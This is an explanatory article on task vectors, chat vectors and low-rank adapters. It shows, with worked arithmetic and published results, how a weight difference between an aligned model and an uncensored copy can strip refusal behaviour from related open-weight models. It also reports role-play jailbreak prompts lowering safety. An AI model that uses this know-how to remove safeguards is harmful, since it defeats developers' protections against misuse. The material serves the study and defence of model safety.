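# Safety-removing weight differences: task vectors, chat vectors and how they compare with trained adapters

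## Checkpoints, weight differences and adapters

A weight difference is the result of subtracting one neural network's weights, the numbers that make it up, from those of another network with the same design. Researchers add such differences to a third network to transfer a learned behaviour without further training. The behaviour at issue here is refusal, which developers train into chat models so that they decline harmful requests. Subtracting a model that refuses from a copy that no longer does gives a difference that can remove refusal from a related model, or restore it if the sign is reversed. Low-rank adapters can make the same kind of change, but they are small add-ons that people train rather than compute by subtraction.

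### From a base model to an uncensored one

A model's weights are numbers that represent the strengths of the connections between a network's nodes, and training adjusts them repeatedly as the model makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). *Loading models*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, which hosts a large public library of models, distinguishes the architecture, or skeleton (how many layers, how large a vocabulary), from the checkpoint, which is a set of weights for that architecture. A newly built architecture has random weights and gives no meaningful output. In practice, a checkpoint is a saved copy of all of a model's weights at one moment, so a single training run can produce dozens of them.

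Two of those moments matter most. The first is the end of pre-training, when the developer has run billions or trillions of examples of text and other content through the network. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal about language and the world but which the developer has not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. The second moment comes after post-training, in which the developer trains the base model further on chosen examples, then rewards the outputs that people prefer and penalises the ones they don't. Some of this training aims at safety, and a model that follows instructions and declines harmful requests as a result is an aligned model.

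Post-training of this kind usually leaves the architecture and number of weights unchanged, so the aligned model differs from its base only in the values of those weights. The changes that produce refusal are spread among these differences, which is why subtracting one model's weights from the other's can capture them.

Developers also put safeguards outside the weights, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider these trivial to disable for anyone who holds the model, since that person decides what software runs around it. The remaining safeguard is the refusal behaviour in the weights, which an uncensored model has lost. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by 10a Labs of such models on public sites, uses "uncensoring" for techniques that deliberately strip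 refusal behaviour from the weights. These include retraining the model to comply, suppressing the internal signal that goes with refusing, and blending in the weights of an already uncensored model.

Neither base models nor uncensored models refuse much, but a base model never learned to hold a conversation, whereas an uncensored model has kept its training in following instructions and lost mostly just the refusals. The weight difference between an aligned model and its base therefore contains everything that post-training taught, while the difference between an aligned model and its uncensored copy should contain little besides refusal and any damage the uncensoring caused.

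### Why nobody can take a checkpoint back

All of this requires that people outside the company have the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the checkpoint, and users send requests to the developer's servers. An open-weight model is one whose checkpoint anyone may download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a hosting developer can do with a model: monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, or shut the model down. The developer can do none of these with a copy that someone has downloaded. The holder of the copy can retrain it, combine it with other models, remove its safety mechanisms and pass the result on, all without the developer's cooperation or knowledge. The developer also can't trace a particular misuse back to its source, which the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*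 (2026) counts among the main risks of open release.

A developer can withdraw a closed model but not an open-weight one, and Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users, but copies remain on private disks and in other people's uploads. 10a Labs found that uncensored models have many repackaged copies, which stay available after the original is removed. A developer can also publish a safer version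 of an open-weight model but can't make anyone switch to it.

The benefits also come from anyone being able to change the weights. People can adapt a model to a language its developer neglected, run it on private data without sending that data anywhere, or audit it from the inside. Allowing only the welcome changes would require weights that resist harmful ones, and researchers are working on this. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so the realistic aim is to make harmful changes take more work. They also report that leaving whole scientific fields out of the pre-training data seems to give durable protection, because the model never acquires the knowledge. They did not find the same durability when the data was filtered to shape simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests.

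### Subtracting one checkpoint from another

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the subtraction the form that most later work uses. Write θ for all the weights of a model, laid out as one long list. Take a pre-trained model with weights θ_pre, fine-tune it on some task to get θ_ft, and subtract entry by entry:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

They call τ a task vector. The step that matters here is the next one, in which τ goes onto some model θ of the same architecture:

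θ_new = θ + λτ

The scaling coefficient λ sets how much of the difference to add, and Ilharco and colleagues choose it by performance on held-out data. If θ is the original pre-trained model and λ is 1, the sum is the fine-tuned model. Other choices of θ or λ generally give a checkpoint that no training run produced.

Subtraction works for any two checkpoints that match in shape, and papers mostly name the difference after the pair used. A chat vector is a chat model's weights minus its base model's. A safety vector is an aligned model's weights minus those of an unaligned copy. Reversing that subtraction gives the safety-removing difference.

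Real models have billions of weights, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an aligned model has the weights 0.50 and −0.20, and its uncensored copy has 0.30 and 0.10. Suppose also that somebody else fine-tuned a sibling model from the same base, perhaps to answer medical questions, and that it also refuses harmful requests.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 0.50 | −0.20 |
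| Uncensored copy | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Difference (uncensored minus aligned) | −0.20 | +0.30 |
| Sibling model | 0.55 | −0.25 |
| Sibling plus difference (λ = 1) | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The sibling's weights have moved, without any retraining, by exactly the difference between the aligned model and its uncensored copy. With λ at 0.5, they would have moved half as far, to (0.45, −0.10).

Reversing the sign of the difference gives the safety vector, (+0.20, −0.30). Adding it to the altered sibling at (0.35, 0.05) returns the sibling to (0.55, −0.25), and adding it to the uncensored copy returns the aligned model. Removing and restoring safety are therefore the same operation with opposite signs of λ. Anyone who publishes a safety vector for repairing models also gives others a way to remove safety, because they can multiply the vector by −1. Similarly, anyone who releases an uncensored copy of a public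 model lets defenders compute a safety vector from the two models.

The symmetry is exact for the numbers, apart from rounding, but much looser for behaviour. Neural networks are not linear, so applying half the difference need not remove half of the refusals. Adding the safety vector to the untouched sibling, which already refuses, gives (0.75, −0.55), a point beyond anything training produced. Ilharco and colleagues describe negating a task vector as this sort of extrapolation. The addition might make the model refuse more or make it worse at everything, and only testing can show which. The calculation also doesn't include any information about where the sibling would have ended up if somebody had uncensored it directly, so using it means assuming that the step that worked for one model will work for the other.

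### The adapter as a difference

Subtracting one checkpoint from another gives one number for every weight in the model. These weights are arranged in large grids, or matrices. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it. If every row is a multiple of one row, the rank is 1, however many rows there are. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) hypothesized that the change fine-tuning makes to each matrix has a low rank, and so is simpler than its size suggests. They therefore trained the change directly in a form that keeps its rank low.

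For a weight matrix W with *d* rows and *k* columns, their method leaves W frozen and adds two thin matrices, B with *d* rows and *r* columns and A with *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is much smaller than *d* or *k*. The layer then computes with

W + BA

in place of W. (The published method also multiplies BA by a constant, which changes nothing in the argument.) B starts at zero, so BA is zero as well and the model at first behaves exactly as before. Training then adjusts only A and B.

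The product BA has the same shape as W but can be much simpler. For example, if B is the column (0.2, −0.1) and A is the row (1, −2, 0.5), then BA has the rows (0.2, −0.4, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.2, −0.05), and the second row is the first times −0.5. Storing B and A takes five numbers instead of six. The saving is much larger when the matrix has thousands of rows and columns, which is why adapter files are so much smaller than the models they modify.

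Hu and colleagues point out that after training, one can add a low-rank adapter's product BA to the original weight matrix W, store the sum as an ordinary weight matrix, and later subtract BA to recover W. The trained matrix minus the original is therefore exactly BA, and *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (Horoi, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) states the same identity. So an adapter is a weight difference found by training, and like any other weight difference, it reverses direction when multiplied by −1.

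An adapter differs from a subtracted difference mostly in being more constrained. It can express only changes of rank at most *r*, and only in the layers its maker chose. Hu and colleagues confined theirs to the attention weights, the part of the network that relates words to one another. A subtracted difference covers every weight and may have any rank. Subtraction takes no data and hardly any computing, but it requires that someone has already produced both checkpoints.

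Someone who has changed a model can publish the change in three forms. A full checkpoint contains all the new weights and runs by itself. A weight difference works only once the recipient adds it to the right original model. An adapter also needs the original, as Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* notes, because its files hold only a small subset of parameters. Adding a difference or an adapter to the original gives the full checkpoint, and subtracting the original from the full checkpoint gives the difference. Converting a difference into an adapter, however, loses information whenever the difference has a higher rank than the adapter allows.

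### Which models can take the sum

Entry-by-entry addition needs two lists of the same length in the same order, so the architectures must match. Ilharco and colleagues give this requirement as the first limitation of their method. Their second limitation is a fact about their experiments, in which every model descended from the same pre-trained starting point.

Common ancestry matters because a weight in the same position can play different roles in separately trained models. Suppose the two weights in the example belong to two interchangeable neurons, and a different training run learned the same things with the neurons swapped. Its aligned model sits at (−0.20, 0.50) and behaves identically. The difference that uncensors it is also swapped, (+0.30, −0.20), and takes it to (0.10, 0.30). Adding the original difference takes it to (−0.40, 0.80) instead. Two models fine-tuned from one base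 avoid this problem because both inherit the same arrangement of neurons, and fine-tuning rarely moves them far from it.

According to Horoi and colleagues, models that share much of their training tend to be connected by straight lines in weight space along which performance stays good, which is a main reason to expect that adding and averaging their weights will work.

Sharing a base model doesn't guarantee that weight differences will combine well. Horoi and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one vision model on eight image tasks for different lengths of time, then merged their weights into a single model. Between 256 and 2,048 training steps, the separate models' average accuracy rose from 88.4% to 90.0%, while the accuracy of the model merged by task arithmetic fell by about three points. Language models showed the same pattern, and the damage was greater for low-rank adapters than for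 fully fine-tuned models. The researchers argue that late training goes largely into memorising a few hard examples, and that merging destroys most of what the models learned from them. The experiments tested classification and question answering, not refusal, so the numbers don't carry over directly. But they suggest that a weight difference from a heavily trained pair may transfer less well than one from a lightly trained pair, even where the heavily trained model performs better on its own.

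## Task arithmetic: making GPT-2 less toxic by subtraction

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a base model. It has no refusals to remove, but it learned from its pre-training text to occasionally write something abusive. In 2022 Ilharco and colleagues tried to remove that tendency by subtraction. They had no copy of GPT-2 that had learned everything except how to be toxic, so they trained a much more toxic copy, calculated how its weights differed from the original's, and moved the original weights in the opposite direction.

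### The experiment

The researchers took a public collection of online comments with toxicity scores, kept those scoring above 0.8 out of 1, and fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on them. Subtracting the resulting task vector τ, scaled by λ, gave the edited model:

θ_new = θ_pre − λτ

They then had each model write a thousand continuations of "I don't care if this is controversial". An automatic toxicity classifier marked 4.8% of the original model's continuations as toxic, 57% of the fine-tuned model's, and 0.8% of the edited model's.

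A model that writes only gibberish would also do well on this test, so they needed a second measure to check that the edited model could still write. They used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts real text. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next:

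perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ))

On a set of Wikipedia articles, the original model had a perplexity of 16.4 and the edited one 16.9. A perplexity of 16.4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16.4 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The edit reduced the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token by about 3%.

The rise in perplexity was small partly because of how the researchers chose λ. They tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and reported the largest that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original. The main finding is how far toxicity fell within that limit.

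| GPT-2 Large | Toxic passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |

The last three rows are controls. A random vector of the same magnitude as the task vector changed nothing, so the vector's direction matters, not just its size. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at predicting toxic comments, got rid of the toxic passages by destroying the model. The resulting model's perplexity was far higher than the roughly 50,000 it would get by guessing uniformly among GPT-2's tokens. Most people would first try fine-tuning on comments with low toxicity scores. This worked, but less well than subtraction on both measures.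 It left 18 toxic passages in a thousand, compared with 8 for subtraction, a difference that is suggestive but not large.

The effect was smaller in smaller models. In GPT-2 Medium, toxic passages fell from 4.3% to 1.8%. In GPT-2 Small, they fell from 3.7% to 2.5%, but the random vector also brought them down to 3.2%. With only a thousand passages per model, the difference between 2.5% and 3.2% could easily be chance. Ilharco and colleagues also tested the models on harder prompts, which other researchers had collected because they tend to draw out toxic text. Subtraction helped there too, but they noted that a good deal of toxicity remained.

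Subtraction had a similar effect on image classifiers. The researchers used CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images to text, and made a task vector for each of eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs or satellite photographs. Subtracting a task's vector from the largest model cut average accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general set of photographs, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%.

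### Adding vectors, including other people's

If subtracting a task vector removes an ability, adding two vectors should give a model both abilities. For pairs of the eight image tasks, the combined model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two models fine-tuned separately on each task. The best model built from all eight vectors kept 91.2%, against 99.4% for a model trained on all the tasks together. Addition is less accurate than joint training, but it needs no training data or further training.

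Task arithmetic can also combine vectors made by different people. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a text model from Google, on four language tasks, then searched Hugging Face for public checkpoints that descended from the same T5 model and had the same shape. They turned each of the 427 they found into a task vector, tried adding it to their own models, and used held-out data to pick the best. Average performance rose from 78.1 to 78.6, a small gain for picking the best of 427 candidates.

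A second test is more informative about whether vectors from strangers' models can be reused. The researchers downloaded six popular T5 models from one outside account on Hugging Face and added their vectors in pairs. All six had been fine-tuned from the same T5 checkpoint, but for different tasks, including summarising news and answering exam questions. On average, the merged models kept 96.7% of the individual models' performance. Because the six models came from a single account, the test can't show whether models from unconnected people would combine as well. Many compatible models were available at the time, as Hugging Face hosted over 3,000 that were fine-tuned from one checkpoint of BERT, another Google text model.

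The remaining operation is analogy. If task A is to B as C is to D, then

τ_D ≈ τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A)

For example, the researchers wanted a model to judge whether Yelp reviews were positive or negative, without using any labelled Yelp reviews. They took the vector for judging Amazon reviews, added the vector for Yelp text in general, and subtracted the vector for Amazon text in general. A mid-sized T5 model edited this way was 93.0% accurate, compared with 92.3% for a model trained only on labelled Amazon reviews and 93.4% for one trained on labelled Yelp reviews.

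Both vectors in the formula's bracket subtract the same pre-trained weights, which cancel, so τ_B − τ_A is the difference between the weights of two fine-tuned models. The safety vector, an aligned model's weights minus those of its unaligned copy, has the same form.

### Why adding weights adds behaviours

It is not obvious that any of this should work, because a neural network's output is a complicated non-linear function of its weights. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way, and over a short distance almost any smooth function looks like a straight line. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x. Then for a small step τ,

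f(x; θ_pre + τ) ≈ f(x; θ_pre) + τ · ∇f(x; θ_pre)

where the gradient ∇f lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. If this held exactly, the effects of two task vectors would simply add up. The second vector would leave the first task alone whenever its dot product with the gradient was zero for every input belonging to the first task.

Ilharco and colleagues measured the angles between task vectors and found most pairs close to perpendicular (orthogonal), which fits this picture. The exceptions were related tasks, such as two that both involve reading digits. The researchers guessed that the vectors interfere so little because they are nearly perpendicular. The angles are weak evidence on their own, because two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular too.

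The straight-line explanation is incomplete. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, replaced CLIP with its straight-line approximation and applied the same task vectors. With all eight vectors added, the smallest CLIP model averaged 71.4% accuracy and its approximation averaged 57.1%, so the real network's curvature must contribute to its accuracy.

They argue that arithmetic instead needs a property they call weight disentanglement, meaning that adding the vector for one task changes the model's outputs only on that task's inputs. This can hold in a network that is far from linear. In CLIP it held well in a small region around the pre-trained weights and broke down as the scaling coefficients went above 1. They also showed that it comes from pre-training, so sharing a starting point is not enough. When they fine-tuned networks from random starting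 weights, the small model reached 48.5% on single tasks, but adding the eight vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as the 5.3% of the untrained network.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, averaged the weights of two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint and found that each layer's activations were close to the average of the two models' activations. This suggests that subtracting τ from the weights removes from each layer's activations roughly what adding τ would have added. More pre-training strengthened the effect, while more fine-tuning made little difference. This layer-by-layer result is in slight tension with the finding that CLIP doesn't behave like its linear approximation. Part of the reason may be that many of the tests of task arithmetic here used a scaling coefficient of 0.4, well short of the full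 fine-tuning step.

In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) propose that the right angles result from a well-trained network using different internal features for different tasks. Using the straight-line approximation, they prove that this separation of features is sufficient for disentanglement and also makes the corresponding columns of the weight matrices perpendicular. They accept that the condition rarely holds fully in practice. When two tasks rely on the same feature, a change made for one also affects the other, and the proof no longer guarantees disentanglement.

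### When subtraction fails

How much two tasks overlap therefore matters a great deal, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, worked out how much for a simplified transformer with one layer. Each task is a yes-or-no question that depends on one pattern in the input, and a number α between −1 and 1 says how similar the two tasks' patterns are. The merged model is

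θ_pre + τ₁ + λτ₂

They prove that it can do both tasks if α is zero or positive and λ is at least about 1 − α. If α is negative, the tasks contradict each other and no λ gives good results on both. Forgetting the second task while keeping the first works for unrelated or contradictory tasks, provided λ isn't too far below zero, and becomes harder the more similar the tasks are.

They tested this on images of coloured digits, where the task is to tell odd from even and colour is a clue. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. By changing how colour correlated with parity, they could make two tasks unrelated, aligned or contradictory.

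| Relation between tasks | Learning both: accuracy on task 1 / task 2 | Forgetting task 2: accuracy on task 1 / task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 91.8% / 88.4% | 95.0% / 50.3% |
| Aligned | 95.6% / 92.5% | 95.2% / 90.5% |
| Contradictory | 79.5% / 62.5% | 94.2% / 5.0% |

In the aligned case, the best λ for forgetting was zero, which leaves out the second vector entirely. The model still got 90.5% on the second task because it had learned that task by learning the first, so there was no way to remove one and keep the other.

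The theorem may not apply to GPT-2. Its proof starts from a network with random weights, which has learned neither task, so the network counts as "forgetting" the second task even if that task's vector was never added. GPT-2's toxicity was already in the weights that Ilharco's team started from, and removing it is a harder problem. Li and colleagues also show that their guarantees hold, with slightly larger errors, when a rank-1 approximation replaces the full task vector, which is relevant to adapters. They say rank 1 is enough because they gave each task a single pattern, and they expect real tasks to need a higher rank.

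Overlap between task vectors also causes problems in larger language models. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) repeats the toxicity experiment on Llama-2-7B, where plain subtraction failed to reduce toxicity effectively without hurting reasoning and general knowledge. The paper attributes this to a component that the toxic vector shares with the vectors of unrelated tasks. Its method compares the toxic vector with those of seven other fine-tuned models, whose training material included physics books and Roman novels, removes what they have in common, and subtracts only the remainder. This beat the best earlier editing method on one toxicity benchmark and was competitive on another. The shared part plausibly includes things that any fine-tuning on text teaches, which should stay in the model.

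### What has changed since 2022

The 2022 scores are now mostly out of date. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Optimization Stagnation*, compare several later methods on the eight image tasks, allowing each to lose at most 5% of the original ImageNet accuracy. For the largest CLIP model, the 2022 method leaves 19.0% accuracy on the task to be forgotten. Fine-tuning the straight-line approximation of the network instead of the network itself lowers this to 7.9%, and a training penalty that discourages interference lowers it to 3.7%. Wang and colleagues' own method, which repeatedly rescales the accumulated weight difference block by block, does only slightly better without labelled data, at 3.6%. Most of the progress has therefore come from producing better vectors during fine-tuning, which is possible only for people who control that step.

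One way around the requirement that models share an architecture is to turn the weight difference into text. *UniDetox* (2025) uses a base model and a toxic copy to generate text to which the base model assigns relatively high probability and the toxic copy relatively low probability. To a first approximation, training on this text moves the weights in the direction −τ, which is roughly what subtracting the task vector did to GPT-2. The text can be used to train a language model of any architecture.

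Another way is to record how fine-tuning changed one model's behaviour and reproduce that change in a different model. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, do this for models that score how well an image matches a caption. They use a fixed set of images and captions and build a table of how much fine-tuning changed each score. The table for a given task has the same dimensions for every model, so a table measured on one model can guide a change to another. For each task, they solve for an adjustment to the target model's last layer that approximately reproduces the table. They then add the adjustments for different tasks, or subtract one to remove a task. Across six model families, adding two tasks this way kept 74% to 80% of the gain that the target's own tables would have given. Subtracting a task's adjustment lowered accuracy on that task by 35.2 points and on a control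 by 4.5 points. The experiments don't cover refusal in chat models, which is a much messier behaviour than an image-matching score.

### From toxicity to refusal

Refusal is in one way an easier target than GPT-2's toxicity, because developers train it in after pre-training and a checkpoint from before that training exists. Reverting to that checkpoint isn't very useful, though, because it also removes the rest of the post-training. The method is interesting because a vector can isolate one behaviour well enough to remove it and leave most of the rest.

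Task arithmetic works the same way whether the behaviour is good or bad. It takes two checkpoints, a sign, and a scaling coefficient that the user picks by whatever score they care about. Ilharco and colleagues chose the coefficient for low toxicity, but someone else could use the same method to make a model refuse less often. In the GPT-2 experiment, subtracting part of the vector gives a model that is toxic 0.8% of the time, while adding the whole vector gives one that is toxic 57% of the time.

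The GPT-2 results are a poor guide to how well negation would remove refusal. Ilharco and colleagues found that negation works best when fine-tuning has greatly strengthened the behaviour, and they warn that behaviour a model already shows strongly is harder to remove. GPT-2 was toxic in about one passage in twenty, while an aligned model refuses most plainly harmful requests. The overlap problem also applies. Subtracting refusal will damage a model's usefulness if the model uses the same features to refuse and to follow instructions, but could do almost no damage if the features are separate.

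## The chat vector: moving chat behaviour and refusals to Chinese models

In 2023 Meta released Llama 2 as a base model and an aligned version, Llama 2 Chat. Both worked mainly in English. Developers who wanted a Chinese chatbot usually continued pre-training the base model on Chinese text. The result wrote better Chinese but had not been trained to chat or to refuse harmful requests. To add both behaviours, developers needed Chinese questions with model answers, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers people prefer. RLHF needs paid annotators, keeps several large models in memory at once and can be unstable. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to get the same result by adding a weight difference to the model.

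Continuing a chat model's pre-training on ordinary Chinese text, instead of adding a chat vector, weakens its chat training. *InstructionCP* (2024) reports the results of doing this to Llama 3's chat model with Traditional Chinese. The model's toxicity score on Chinese prompts, measured with ToxiGen, rose from 0.14 to 0.26, and it still answered half of the Chinese prompts in English.

### Adding the chat vector

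Write θ_base for Llama 2's weights, θ_chat for Llama 2 Chat's and θ_CP for the weights after continued pre-training on Chinese. The method is

τ = θ_chat − θ_base

θ_new = θ_CP + τ

This is task arithmetic with a scaling coefficient of 1, except that the model receiving the vector has already moved away from the base. Writing out that movement gives

θ_new = θ_base + (θ_CP − θ_base) + (θ_chat − θ_base)

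so the result is Llama 2 plus a "Chinese" difference and a "chat" difference. The order makes no difference. Adding the Chinese difference to Llama 2 Chat would give the same weights. The chat vector itself needs no Chinese conversations and no Chinese refusals, so the open question was whether refusals that Llama 2 Chat had learned mostly in English would work in Chinese.

Huang and colleagues continued pre-training the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, including news, Wikipedia and government reports. They also fine-tuned a version of this model on about 80,000 prompts and answers GPT-4 had generated. This let them test the vector on a model that already followed instructions in Chinese and on one that didn't.

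### The safety test

The researchers took 200 prompts from each of seven categories in a Chinese safety benchmark and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each response was safe. They told GPT-3.5 that a response to an unsafe prompt should reject or disapprove of the prompt. The table gives the unsafe rate for four versions of the Traditional Chinese model, with the average of the seven categories in the bottom row.

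| Category | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned + chat vector | Chat vector, no fine-tuning | Llama 2 Chat, then Chinese training and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 66.0% | 7.5% | 13.5% | 13.0% |
| Unfairness and discrimination | 24.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 11.5% |
| Crime | 37.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% | 14.5% |
| Physical harm | 1.5% | 2.0% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Mental health | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Privacy and property | 15.5% | 6.0% | 6.5% | 11.0% |
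| Ethics | 4.0% | 1.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Average | 21.4% | 3.4% | 6.1% | 7.9% |

The vector made the biggest difference where the fine-tuned model gave the most unsafe answers. For physical harm and mental health, the fine-tuned model already gave almost none, and the change from 1.5% to 2.0% is one response in 200. The 80,000 training examples had evidently taught the model to answer questions but not when to refuse. For example, when asked how to obtain illegal drugs, the fine-tuned model listed ways to do so. With the vector added, it declined and offered to help with something else.

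The researchers also had the models continue about 2,200 unfinished passages, many chosen because they tend to draw out abuse, and used an automatic classifier to score the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1. Without fine-tuning, adding the vector lowered the average score from 0.16 to 0.07 in Chinese and from 0.32 to 0.08 in English.

The protection was much weaker against prompts that used role-play instructions as an attack. On 1,000 of these prompts, the fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers 46.6% of the time without the vector and 32.1% with it. The model with the vector but no fine-tuning gave unsafe answers 23.0% of the time. Fine-tuning may have made the model more willing to go along with whatever role the prompt gave it, but Huang and colleagues didn't investigate this.

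All of these results come from automatic graders, and Huang and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation. They also couldn't compare the vector with RLHF done directly in Chinese, because the data Meta used for Llama 2 Chat isn't available. They didn't count how often the models refused harmless requests, though a vector that strengthens refusal might make such refusals more common.

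### Half the vector, half the refusals?

The researchers repeated the experiment on Chinese-LLaMA, another 13-billion-parameter model with continued pre-training in Chinese, and on its fine-tuned version. The vector caused a different problem in these models, which often answered in English. The chat scores in this table are GPT-4's ratings, out of 10, of answers to the 80 general questions in the Vicuna benchmark.

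| Chinese-LLaMA 13B | Safety answers in Chinese | Unsafe rate, insults | Unsafe rate, crime | Chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 20.9% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 7.07 |
| Half vector | 99.9% | 47.5% | 17.0% | 4.61 |
| Fine-tuned, no vector | 100% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 7.58 |
| Fine-tuned + full vector | 48.1% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 7.86 |
| Fine-tuned + half vector | 100% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 7.89 |

With the full vector and no fine-tuning, the model had an unsafe rate of 2.5%, but it answered safety prompts in Chinese only about a fifth of the time. Refusals in English count as safe, so the low unsafe rate overstates how useful the model was to a Chinese speaker. Halving the vector fixed the language problem but lost most of the safety and chat ability. Unsafe answers about insults rose to 47.5%, and the chat score fell from 7.07 to 4.61.

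The fine-tuned model with half the vector answered entirely in Chinese and had the lowest unsafe rates in the table, so fine-tuning first seems to avoid the trade-off. But this model already gave few unsafe answers without the vector (5.0% for insults), which left little room for improvement. The experiment shows that half a vector doesn't harm a model that is already fairly safe, but it is much weaker evidence that half a vector can make an unsafe model safe.

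There are no safety scores for Chinese-LLaMA with neither fine-tuning nor a vector, so it's also unclear whether the half vector removed some of the unsafe answers or hardly any. How often models answered in Chinese varied too. The researchers' own Traditional Chinese model answered 62.6% of the safety prompts in Chinese with the full vector, and all of them once it was also fine-tuned. The researchers tried only coefficients of 0.5 and 1 and left a method for finding the best one to later work.

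### Refusal as part of a bundle

Besides refusals, Llama 2's chat vector apparently transfers a tendency to answer in English and the ability to keep track of a conversation. The fine-tuning data had only single questions and answers, but in a sample conversation the fine-tuned model with the vector recalled something the user had earlier asked it to remember. Llama 2 Chat failed to follow the same instruction after Chinese pre-training and fine-tuning. Chat ability and safety also fell together in the half-strength test, as one would expect if a single coefficient controls both.

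This suggests that a chat vector passes on its donor's refusal behaviour. If the donor was a chat model that never learned to refuse, or had lost its refusals, the vector should carry chat ability without them. Huang and colleagues didn't test this inference. They did try vectors from two other chat models built on Llama 2, Xwin and Tulu 2, which got chat scores of 7.28 and 6.85 on the Traditional Chinese model, against 7.03 for Meta's vector, but they didn't measure safety for these.

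The inference is still fairly safe. Neither the Chinese base model nor such a donor would have any refusal training, so nothing in the sum would produce refusals. The fine-tuned Traditional Chinese model also shows that a model can chat well without refusing reliably. It had a chat score of 6.13 but gave unsafe answers to two thirds of the insult prompts. Its behaviour came from training, though, not from a transferred vector. These results don't show whether someone could remove refusals from a vector that already has them, which depends on whether safety has its own directions in the weights.

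### When the vocabularies differ

Huang and colleagues tried the method on other models and languages, again measuring only chat quality. A Korean version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 6.08 with the chat vector, while a fine-tuned Korean model without it scored 4.15. Breeze, a model from the Mistral family with continued pre-training in Traditional Chinese, scored 7.77 with the Mistral chat vector, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's own chat version. For Breeze, however, they used half the vector and left out the embedding and output layers.

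These two layers each have one row of weights per token in the model's vocabulary, the embedding layer for tokens the model can read and the output layer for tokens it can write. Developers who adapt a model to a new language often change the vocabulary so that words in that language take fewer tokens. If they add tokens, as Breeze's developers did, the layers no longer have the same shape as the original model's, so their weights can't be subtracted or added. If they replace tokens without changing the total, the arithmetic can still be done, but it adds the changes for one token to the row for another.

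Nakashima, Nozaki and colleagues at Ricoh, the Japanese electronics company, ran into the second case in *日本語を主とした日・英・中トリリンガル 700億パラメータモデルの構築* (2025). They built a 70-billion-parameter model for Japanese, English and Chinese from a Japanese version of Llama 3, with a new vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Llama 3's vocabulary is the same size, but the two share only 52,917 tokens. The researchers tried three ways of adding Llama 3's chat vector and showed how each resulting model replied to "hello" in Japanese. Adding the whole vector unchanged produced unnatural Japanese. Leaving out the embedding and output layers produced a sensible greeting, followed by a word fragment that the model kept repeating.

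The approach that worked rebuilt those two layers of the vector for the new vocabulary. It split each new token's text using the old vocabulary, then averaged the vector's rows for the resulting old tokens. With this fix the model gave a clean greeting. Its score on a Japanese test of instruction-following rose from 4.02 to 4.22, and to 4.40 when the researchers also added a vector from their own fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored 4.45. The comparison between the three approaches is based on sample outputs, and the paper doesn't report a safety test.

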